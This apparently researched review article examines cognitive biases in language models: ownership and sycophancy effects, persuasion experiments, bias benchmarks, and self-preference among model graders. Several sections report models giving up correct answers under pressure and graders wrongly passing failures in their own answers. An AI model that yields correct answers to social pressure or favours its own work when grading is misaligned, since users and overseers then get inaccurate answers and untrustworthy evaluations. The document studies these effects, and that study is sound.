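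Kumaran and colleagues rejected sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views, as an explanation for all these results. They argued that a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and should not resist advice more when its own answer is visible. This argument depends on how sycophancy is defined, because a model that learned in post-training to back down when criticised, but not to give extra weight to agreement, would also over-react only to opposing advice. The researchers themselves suggest that training on human preferences may cause the over-reaction.

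They also rejected confirmation bias, which would make the model give extra weight to advice that supports its answer. The model gave such advice about the right weight when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was usually above 0.9 already, so the experiment could not show whether supporting advice had too much influence in that case. People tend to favour information that supports a choice they have made. If models learned to handle advice by imitating people, we would expect them to over-react to supporting advice rather than to opposing advice.

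### Ownership in later tests

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also compares a model's own answers with identical ones from the user. The researchers used exam questions with four options. They placed each option either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

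The model's average confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher for answers in its own reply than for answers in the user's message, depending on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. An existing preference can't explain this, because every option appeared in both places, including those the model would never have picked. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in its own reply, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

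Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as a sign that they were confident in it. That inference would often be fair in ordinary use, but here the researchers had written the answers. They also argue that the result runs counter to sycophancy, which should favour the user's answers. This is less convincing, because the user's message listed an answer below the question without saying that the user believed it. In one version, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the answer's position may not explain the whole difference.

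In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale. After finding the answer each model preferred, they presented the dilemma again with a different answer and told the model that this answer came from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the new answer as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than the answer it had originally preferred.

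| Model | Own earlier answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Ownership mattered much less in the other five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4). They adopted planted answers 5 to 27 points more often when the prompt called the answers their own than when it attributed them to another AI, and the difference was smallest for GPT-5.4.

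Wang and Koch traced the effect to the word "your" by testing four versions of the prompt on 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of planted answers when the prompt said "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3% without "your" and 24.2% without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect. The wording made no difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

In these tests, no earlier reply in the context contradicted the false claim. This may be why GPT-4o accepted it so readily, even though many models reject a false account of a choice they can check.

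Accepting the claim is also more reasonable for a moral dilemma than for a question about latitude. When someone asks for your opinion, a reliable report of your earlier answer tells you something about that opinion, while another person's answer does not. Wang and Koch conclude that the models' resistance patterns appear inherited from people rather than rational, since ownership is not a form of evidence. But ownership can be evidence of what one thinks, even if it isn't evidence of what is right. The large differences between models also suggest that training choices matter.

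### Holding out against arguments

In a second stage, Wang and Koch tested whether models would keep the planted answers they had adopted when given an argument for their original preference. They presented each dilemma again with the same claim about where the answer came from. Most models still favoured the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, while Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The claimed source of the answer no longer seemed to matter. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the answers it had adopted, whether the prompt attributed them to GPT-4o itself, the user or another AI.

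Wang and Koch take this to mean that adopting an answer and sticking to it are separate processes. Their data don't establish that, because the comparison covers only the answers the model adopted in the first stage. GPT-4o adopted just 17% of the answers attributed to another AI, and these may have been the ones it already found most acceptable. Over both stages, it adopted and kept about 22% of the answers attributed to itself, 11% of those attributed to the user and 4% of those attributed to another AI, so ownership still considerably affected which answers it ended up with.

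The second stage also used a new prompt that contained nothing the model had written in the first. It tested whether the model would keep an answer described as its earlier one when given an argument against it, which is not quite the same as testing whether a model defends a position it has taken.

Another of their experiments started from the model's real first judgment. Three copies of the same model then argued for positions assigned by the researchers. When all three opposed the first judgment, five of the more capable models abandoned it in 41.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. When one copy agreed and two disagreed, the five became more confident in their first judgment on average. GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.27, compared with 0.13 when all three copies agreed with it.

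This looks very different from the over-reaction to criticism in the latitude experiment, even though both experiments tested GPT-4o. Here the disagreement came as moral arguments instead of a letter and an accuracy figure, and no formula gives the correct response to a moral argument. A model's reaction to disagreement evidently depends a good deal on the task.

Models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers to factual questions under repeated pressure. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, tried to talk six older models out of correct answers over four rounds of persuasion. Llama 3.2-3B gave up a correct answer on 95.7% of a set of general yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 16.0%. The rates were higher on medical questions, at 98.5% and 57.1%. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen 2.5-7B resisted persuasion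 better on average than the 72B version.

Asking the models to state their confidence made them change their answers sooner. Further training on examples of persuasion helped some models. Mistral 7B kept its answer in 79.3% of cases, up from 35.7%, but Llama models stayed below 14%. These experiments only used persuasion toward wrong answers, so a model that ignored all persuasion would have got a perfect score, even though models should sometimes change their answers.

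### Standing by an answer

A model may also have to decide whether an answer is good enough to give to a user. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer in a separate prompt and chose whether to submit it or say "I don't know". Four of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length before answering.

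Kumaran used a measure called AUROC to compare how well confidence predicted correctness and commitment. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ratings predict correctness no better than chance, and 1 means they separate correct and wrong answers perfectly. For commitment, the comparison is between answers the model submitted and answers it withheld.

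Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. The difference was about as large in the reasoning models as in the others. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens did not show this difference.

Stated confidence might predict the decision better than it predicts the truth simply because the models submit any answer whose stated confidence is high enough. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, in the four models that didn't reason at length. The remainder still predicted whether the model would submit an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Part of stated confidence apparently has more to do with the model's willingness to stand by an answer than with whether the answer is right.

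This result may have an explanation other than choice-supportive bias. Both prompts described the answer as the model's own, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would be less willing to submit somebody else's. Both also asked the model to assess a finished answer, while the token probabilities were measured as it was answering. Two assessments of the same text may agree with each other for reasons unrelated to whose answer it is, such as how plausible it looks.

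An answer can also affect what a model says about a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models on 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the model's first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured the effect on the second:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No",

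where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". If the probability of a second "Yes" is 60% after a first "Yes" and 40% after a first "No", the coupling is 0.41 − (−0.41), or about 0.81. A negative coupling means that the first answer pushes the second the other way.

The models' first answers shifted their second ones, although nothing in the prompt asked for consistency. Since Armstrong chose the first answers, the models' existing preferences can't explain the shift. But in the main version, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. A person who calls chess a sport is probably more likely to call it physically demanding, so the first answer is evidence about the person the model is supposed to be. Armstrong also used a version with an ordinary assistant prompt, where this explanation is weaker.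 Even there, some consistency is sensible, because answers to related questions should fit together.

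## Test batteries: how much of the human pattern models reproduce

If models inherited human biases wholesale from their training text, they should show many of these biases, each in the human direction. An experiment on a single bias can't test that, so researchers also use batteries, which test the same model for many biases.

### Early tests on GPT-3 and its successors

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the largest GPT-3 model twelve classic problems from psychology. One describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. It also got trick questions wrong, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines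 make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. It solved six of the twelve problems, and people commonly make the same mistakes it made on the other six.

Small changes to the problems produced much stranger mistakes. When told that 85% of a city's taxis were green and 15% blue, GPT-3 put the chance that a taxi in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz warned that the original problems, or similar ones, were probably in GPT-3's training data. In choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed only three of six biases known from people. For example, it preferred guaranteed outcomes to slightly better risky ones, and its choices depended on whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 reproduced four effects from human experiments, mostly related to how people process numbers, but showed no anchoring.

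In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in large language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's models made fewer errors on cognitive tests of this kind as they grew, and GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, according to the review in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026). The same review describes a study of GPT-3.5 in which many of the wrong answers differed from those people give. Some were arithmetic errors, and others came after correct reasoning.

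These results are hard to explain if models simply inherit biases from their training text. ChatGPT had learned from text similar to GPT-3's, so greater ability or post-training must have removed the errors, unless the later models remembered the solutions. Memory doesn't seem to explain everything the later models did. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that another team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 decision biases and found that they behaved much the same on well-known problems as on newly written ones.

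### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a far larger battery, first released in 2024. They started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and selected 30 that are often discussed in management research. For each bias they wrote two versions of a decision problem, a control and a treatment with an element meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 business scenarios, with five test cases per bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. The team checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result.

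In the anchoring test, a manager decides what share of a resource to spend on one purpose, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the manager is first asked whether they intend to allocate more than, for example, 87%. In the framing test, which uses a seven-point rating scale, Malberg and colleagues put the positive description in the control version and the equivalent negative description in the treatment version.

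They number the answer options from 1 upward and usually calculate

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (larger of the two answers),

where k is +1 or −1 and sets the sign. A score of 0 means the answer didn't change, and a positive score means it moved in the human direction. Suppose a model rates a service 6 when 90% of customers are satisfied and 4 when 10% are dissatisfied. With k = +1, its framing score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. A longer version of the formula first measures how far each answer is from a reference value, which for anchoring would naturally be the anchor.

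Dividing by the larger answer makes the same change score higher at the low end of the scale. A two-step fall from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, while one from 3 to 1 scores 0.67. Scores for different biases are therefore hard to compare if the answers lie in different parts of the scale.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average score was positive for 24 of the 30 biases, and they concluded that most known human biases are present in most models. But the scores varied widely between biases. Eleven biases averaged above 0.2, among them framing (0.41), anchoring (0.39) and loss aversion (0.33). Twelve averaged between −0.1 and 0.1, so the models showed little or no overall shift in either direction on those.

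Two biases were strongly reversed in the models, which imitation doesn't readily explain. People tend to prefer the status quo, but the models preferred change, with an average score of −0.42. People also tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, whereas the models preferred to sell the losing investments (−0.69).

The tests closest to choice-supportive bias showed weak effects on average. In the test for escalation of commitment, the model considers whether to reverse a decision that now looks mistaken, which the prompt attributes either to the model or to someone else. Models stuck to decisions attributed to them only slightly more than to other people's, with an average score of 0.07. In the test for confirmation bias, the model judges how many arguments against a proposal are relevant, either before or after it has supposedly decided on the proposal.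 The average score was 0.15, mostly because of high scores from a few models, such as Gemma 2 9B at 0.72. GPT-4o scored 0.00.

Such differences are common in the results. In-group bias, for example, ranged from 0.00 in GPT-4o to 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B, and neither size nor general ability clearly predicted how biased a model was. As with choice-supportive bias, this variation is hard to explain by pretraining text alone. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* later used the benchmark to look for the causes of these differences.

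Noise also affects the comparison between models. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked options at random. Its scores averaged 0.00 when positive and negative scores could cancel, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, higher than any real model's (0.30 to 0.40). A high average absolute score can therefore mean that a model's answers are erratic, with no consistent bias.

Some tests also count sensible behaviour as bias. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the wish for information that couldn't change a decision. The control question is how confident the model is about a course of action, and the treatment question is whether it needs more information. A cautious manager could reasonably be confident and still want more information.

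The loss aversion test has a different problem. It offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of winning more than twice that gain or losing an amount equal to it. Malberg and colleagues say the gamble has the higher expected value, but by their formula this is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. With a sure gain of 100 and a prize of 250, the gamble is worth (250 − 100)/2, or 75, so a model that takes the 100 has made the better choice.

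### Do newer models lean the other way?

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used part of this benchmark to test seven models from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3. Most date from 2025, so they are newer than those Malberg and colleagues tested but well behind the best models of late 2026. Kraishan picked 30 decision problems, five for each of six biases, and had every model answer each version ten times at each reasoning setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The score was the average shift between control and treatment, as a fraction of the whole scale.

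| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, average of 20 models | Kraishan, average of seven models | Corrected p-value in the newer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.139 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 | 0.256 |

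(Availability is the tendency to judge something more likely when an example comes easily to mind.)

Kraishan concluded that only anchoring, which was positive in all seven models, ran in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven, but with five problems per bias, only the framing result was consistent enough across problems to be statistically reliable. For loss aversion, the 95% interval included zero (−0.914 to +0.031). Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made the models overcorrect.

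This would be strong evidence against wholesale inheritance, but it may come from a mistake in the sign. Kraishan's formula is

score = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (number of options − 1),

with k taken from the benchmark. Malberg and colleagues subtract the other way round, treatment from control, and their k fits that order. In the example above, the model rated a service 6 under the positive description and 4 under the negative one, which is what people tend to do. Kraishan's formula gives it (4 − 6)/6, or −0.33, and so counts an ordinary framing effect as a reversed one.

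The results fit this explanation well. All the biases except anchoring have opposite signs in the two studies, and confirmation bias and escalation are almost the same size in both. Anchoring could be an exception because the benchmark can score it by distance from the anchor. Kraishan's formula has no term for that distance, so with k = +1 it gives a positive score whenever the treatment answer is higher, as it would be after a high anchor such as 87%.

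Kraishan writes that a positive score always indicates a bias in the human direction, so the analysis code may make a correction that the published formula leaves out. This should be easy to check because the code and data are public. Until somebody checks, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models differ from people. If the signs are wrong, the newer models lean in the human direction on all six biases, as the older ones did on average.

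### Does reasoning help?

Kraishan mainly asked whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. The answer depends mostly on the size of the shifts, so a sign error would not affect it. In all four families, the average shift was slightly larger with reasoning than without. The overall difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.157).

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either, but the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and only Claude's reasoning grew with the limit, from 0 to averages of 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model always reason, and they often exceeded the 1,024-token limit.

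In Claude and GPT-5.1, the signed scores became slightly more negative as reasoning increased. Kraishan describes this as moving further from the human direction, but if the signs are wrong, the models mostly moved toward human biases.

Experiments on anchoring alone had found less of it in some reasoning models. Kraishan's results don't rule that out, since five problems are too few to detect a modest improvement. The problems also involve judging how to divide a budget, so they have no correct answer that a model could reach by reasoning.

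Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchoring effect on all five anchoring problems and in five of the seven models, but the overall reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). It averaged 1.5 percentage points of budget, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect of about 16 points.

### Counting biased answers

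Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and counted how often each model gave the biased answer. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, then used software to vary the names, numbers and amount of detail, making 27,500 prompts per model. One scenario describes a man in a baggy designer shirt and a formally dressed man, and the model has to say which is the photographer. The unbiased answer is that it could be either.

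The share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. For comparison, somebody who picked at random among the three answers about the photographer would give the biased one a third of the time. The method doesn't compare answers with and without the trigger, so it can count ignorance as bias. In one example, the model reads about 130,000 travellers on Florida's roads and then has to estimate the state's population. A low estimate counts as anchoring, even if the model would have given the same one without seeing that number.

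Within one family of models, the biases changed with size in quite different ways.

| Bias | Biased answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Biased answers, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 60% | 9% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 24% |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | 57% | 60% |

Knowledge may explain some of the improvement on anchoring, but it doesn't help a model answer the question about the photographer, because neither the prompt nor general knowledge contains the answer. In many of these scenarios, a model that always names somebody would produce the same result as one that relies on a stereotype.

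Reasoning models did better on framing. Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer 40% of the time, compared with 14% for a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On anchoring, the two were almost equal, at 28% and 27%. One framing problem compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to one with an 83% success rate. A model can solve it by converting one figure into the other, which reasoning makes easy. In Kraishan's study, the two descriptions in a framing problem appear in separate prompts, so the model can't compare them.

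*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four existing benchmarks and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its problems on judgment biases came from Malberg and colleagues. On these, the average answer was 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points lower in the treatment condition than in the control. Some human biases should raise the answer and others should lower it, so the average change doesn't show whether the models resemble people.

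The largest effect was in survey questions, where all three models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Prompts intended to reduce bias greatly reduced this preference but slightly worsened the judgment biases. *CogBias* attributes the preference to the way models are trained, and they would not obviously learn it from human judgment.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. The probes distinguished biased from unbiased conditions with 97.8% accuracy. But the researchers had told the models to trust a mental shortcut in one condition and not to trust it in the other, so the probes may have detected the instruction rather than the bias. The researchers got better evidence by altering the activations along the direction that separated the two conditions, which cut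 the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. In Qwen, doing this for biases of judgment also lowered scores on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points.

Models can also be more biased than people. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Cheung and colleagues as finding that language models amplify human biases in moral decisions. These biases could still be inherited. Simple imitation would produce biases about as strong as people's, but the way software picks a model's answers can exaggerate what the model learned. If 60% of people choose the biased option and a model learns exactly that proportion, software that always takes the most probable answer will choose the biased option every time.

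### Why the batteries disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use the same name for different tests. Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B had the strongest confirmation bias in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, with scores of 0.69 to 0.72. In the scenarios by Knipper and colleagues, the same three models gave the biased answer at most 1% of the time. In the Malberg test, the model judges whether objections are still relevant after a decision. In one of the Knipper scenarios, a patient expects flu but a doctor sees signs of strep, and the model is asked which medication to request.

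Even the direction of a bias can depend on the prompt. Jhang notes that the models in the benchmark preferred change on average, while those in experiments by the economist John Horton and colleagues preferred the status quo.

Results depend on how answers are scored as well as on the questions. *CogBias* averages raw shifts, Knipper and colleagues count biased answers, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) scores a biased answer 1, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a rational one 0. Neither of the last two methods can give a negative score, so a model that overcorrects looks the same as one with no bias. The studies also sample answers differently. Malberg and colleagues used 1,000 test cases per bias and took the most probable answer to each, while Kraishan used five and averaged ten answers to each. The first approach is better for testing whether a bias holds across situations, and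 the second for measuring how strong it is in a particular one.

These batteries also take the expected direction of human bias from earlier psychological research instead of testing people on the same problems. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work on framing, much of which used artificial data or tested models and people on different material. A positive score on a budgeting problem written by GPT-4o shows that a model's answer moved in the expected direction, but not that managers' answers would move as far, or at all.

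Finally, the biases themselves may have changed between generations of models. The 20 models from 2024 showed hindsight bias in the human direction, averaging 0.33, whereas the newer models that Jhang tested showed the opposite bias, though with different prompts. Running the benchmark on current models with its original scoring method would show whether the models or only the tests had changed, as long as the models have not trained on its published questions.

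## Ratings data: whether model graders prefer familiar text

To look for familiarity bias, researchers mostly work with ratings of existing texts.

### Summaries of news articles

In May 2024, Stureborg and colleagues compared a 2023 version of GPT-4 with human experts using SummEval, a public set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The experts had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers had GPT-4 score the same summaries, then grouped the summaries by score and averaged the perplexity within each group.

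| Quality | Perplexity of summaries GPT-4 scored 2 | Scored 5 | Perplexity of summaries experts scored 2 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Good writing may be more predictable, so GPT-4's scores need to be compared with the experts'. For coherence, summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 had an average perplexity 2.81 lower than those it scored 2, while the gap for the experts' scores was 0.44. For fluency, the gaps were similar, at 1.44 for GPT-4 and 1.32 for the experts. Smooth, predictable wording is a fair reason to call a summary fluent, but GPT-4 may also have given it more weight than the experts did when scoring coherence and relevance.

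These averages also depend on how each rater uses the scale. A grader that gives 2 and 5 only in extreme cases will have more extreme averages at those scores, even if it ranks the summaries exactly as the experts do. Random disagreement among the experts would also bring their averages closer together, but this explanation is less likely because GPT-4 was less consistent than they were. Agreement was 0.659 among the experts and 0.587 among repeated GPT-4 ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

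GPT-4 also tended to give summaries higher scores when the source article had lower perplexity, although it was not supposed to grade the article. Articles whose summaries it scored 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those whose summaries it scored 5. The corresponding averages for the experts' scores were 7.67 and 7.63. If predictable articles were simply easier to summarise well, the experts should have given their summaries higher scores too.

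Stureborg and colleagues measured how predictable the summaries were (their perplexity) using text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model related to the grader, rather than the grader itself. They also did not alter the texts, so style or subject could explain part of the pattern.

### Their own text, or any predictable text?

Graders often favour answers they wrote themselves, which researchers call self-preference. The SummEval summaries came from many different systems, and this led Stureborg and colleagues to suggest that self-preference is one case of a broader familiarity bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper first released in October 2024, tested the idea on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Eight of the models that had written the answers also graded them, and saw each pair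 in both orders. For each grader, the researchers calculated

self-preference = P(grader picks its own answer | people preferred that answer) − P(grader picks the other answer | people preferred the other answer).

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, or 94.5%. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42.5%. The difference between the two rates, 0.520, was the largest among the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models from 2023, also showed considerable self-preference. The differences for the other five models were close to zero, and three were slightly negative.

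This measure counts people's choices as correct, which can make a good grader look biased. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people pick the better answer 90% of the time. They would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the data. A perfect grader would agree with them in 99% of those pairs but in only 32% of the rest, where people were mostly wrong. It would score 0.67 despite having no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews later work with better controls. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), for example, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained after a comparison with each grader's general voting pattern. Another team tested 20 graders on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

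To test whether perplexity explained self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the grader and people picked the first answer at each level. They couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so this analysis excludes the model with the largest self-preference. Four of the six remaining models (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did too.

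When the difference in perplexity was the same, the same four models treated their own answers much like other answers. All the models also found their own answers more predictable on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that graders favour their own text because it is familiar, not because they wrote it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because only two of the four models showed much self-preference. The results for oasst-pythia-12B also fit it poorly. This model favoured predictable answers, and its own answers were predictable to it, yet it slightly undervalued them. Wataoka and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4's preference for its own answers often reflected policy. Asked to list "the blue items", GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer,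 perhaps because it treated such a warning as appropriate.

### Newer graders

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 graders, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from the Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Gemma 3 families. The graders checked answers against a list of yes-or-no requirements. On two of the three benchmarks, software could establish whether an answer really met each one, so the results didn't depend on anyone's taste. The researchers looked at requirements that an answer failed and calculated

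ratio = share the grader wrongly passes in its own answers / average share it wrongly passes in answers from unrelated models.

When grading a test of following instructions, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80% of the failures in its own answers and 62% of those in unrelated models' answers, a ratio of 1.30. The same ratio for GPT-5 on a programming benchmark was about 20.

If familiarity explained all of this, the ratio should be 1 among answers that a grader finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues checked this for the nine graders whose perplexities they could compute. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions, though the last figure is not significantly different from 1. They concluded that perplexity doesn't account for self-preference, but their main evidence is the programming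 result. Predictability also varies within that quarter, and a grader's own answers may still have been the more predictable ones.

The graders' ability to recognise their own work seemed to matter more. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a grader correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. Familiarity could still play a part, because a model may recognise its own writing partly by how predictable it is.

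Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers. They used larger and smaller models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collected 9,312 judgments. Answers got an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from graders in the same family than from other graders. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect.

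Text from a grader's own model family was much more predictable to it, with an average log probability per token of −0.69, versus −1.38 for text from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the researchers added this predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, length and style, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that predictability doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the effect, because something else that models in a family share could make text both more predictable to the grader and more highly rated by it.

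Żatuchin's own analysis points to a taste that models share across families. It uses a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%. Each model should find its own text especially predictable, so a simple perplexity account says it should favour that text most. Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text and other models' text, and found a difference of only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of five points. (Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in the question, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.)

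Familiarity in a broader sense could explain this result, since the same kind of prose may be predictable to all models trained on similar text. But neither Laurito's team nor Żatuchin measured perplexity, so the shared preference could equally be for some other quality that model-written descriptions have and human-written ones lack.

### Familiar languages and familiar facts

Graders also tend to prefer answers in English. If this were only a preference for low perplexity, it should disappear when an English answer and one in another language are equally predictable. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to grade text in many languages. They told it to pick the correct one of two answers to an exam question and to ignore the language. Before measuring perplexity, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the grader's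 usual phrasing so that unusual wording wouldn't raise the perplexity.

The grader's preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When an English and a Chinese answer were equally predictable, the grader still tended to prefer the English one. The effect of language beyond perplexity was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their perplexity figures could exaggerate this separate effect.

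In *OffsetBias* (2024), Park and colleagues described familiar-knowledge bias, which *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines as a preference for answers describing knowledge common in real-world data. For example, a grader with this bias might prefer an answer that repeats an old proverb even though the user asked for a new version. Perplexity would capture part of this bias, since well-known statements are usually predictable. But the bias concerns what an answer says, so it could persist even if the answer were reworded to be less predictable.

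### Changing the text

The obvious way to test whether model graders prefer familiar text is to make a text more or less predictable without changing its quality, and see whether its score changes. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried this with short stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, but the methods that made stories less predictable also spoiled some of them, leaving too few good ones for a clean comparison. Awuni and colleagues identify the same experiment as the direct test of the mechanism.

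Other researchers have changed the style of answers, which is a looser test. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a pair in the same style, such as a humorous one. Żatuchin reports that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Familiar style therefore seems to be part of the cause, although rewriting the answers might also have changed their quality. The remaining preference presumably comes from what the answers say.

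*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) went further and had the grader paraphrase its competitor's answer. That should have put both answers in the grader's style and reduced any bias towards familiar wording. Instead, when the grader's own answer was the worse one, the grader favoured it more often than before the paraphrase. The study suggests that with the difference in style gone, the grader relied more on whether it agreed with the answer. A model that gets a question wrong will tend to make the same mistake when it grades, even if the right answer is paraphrased.

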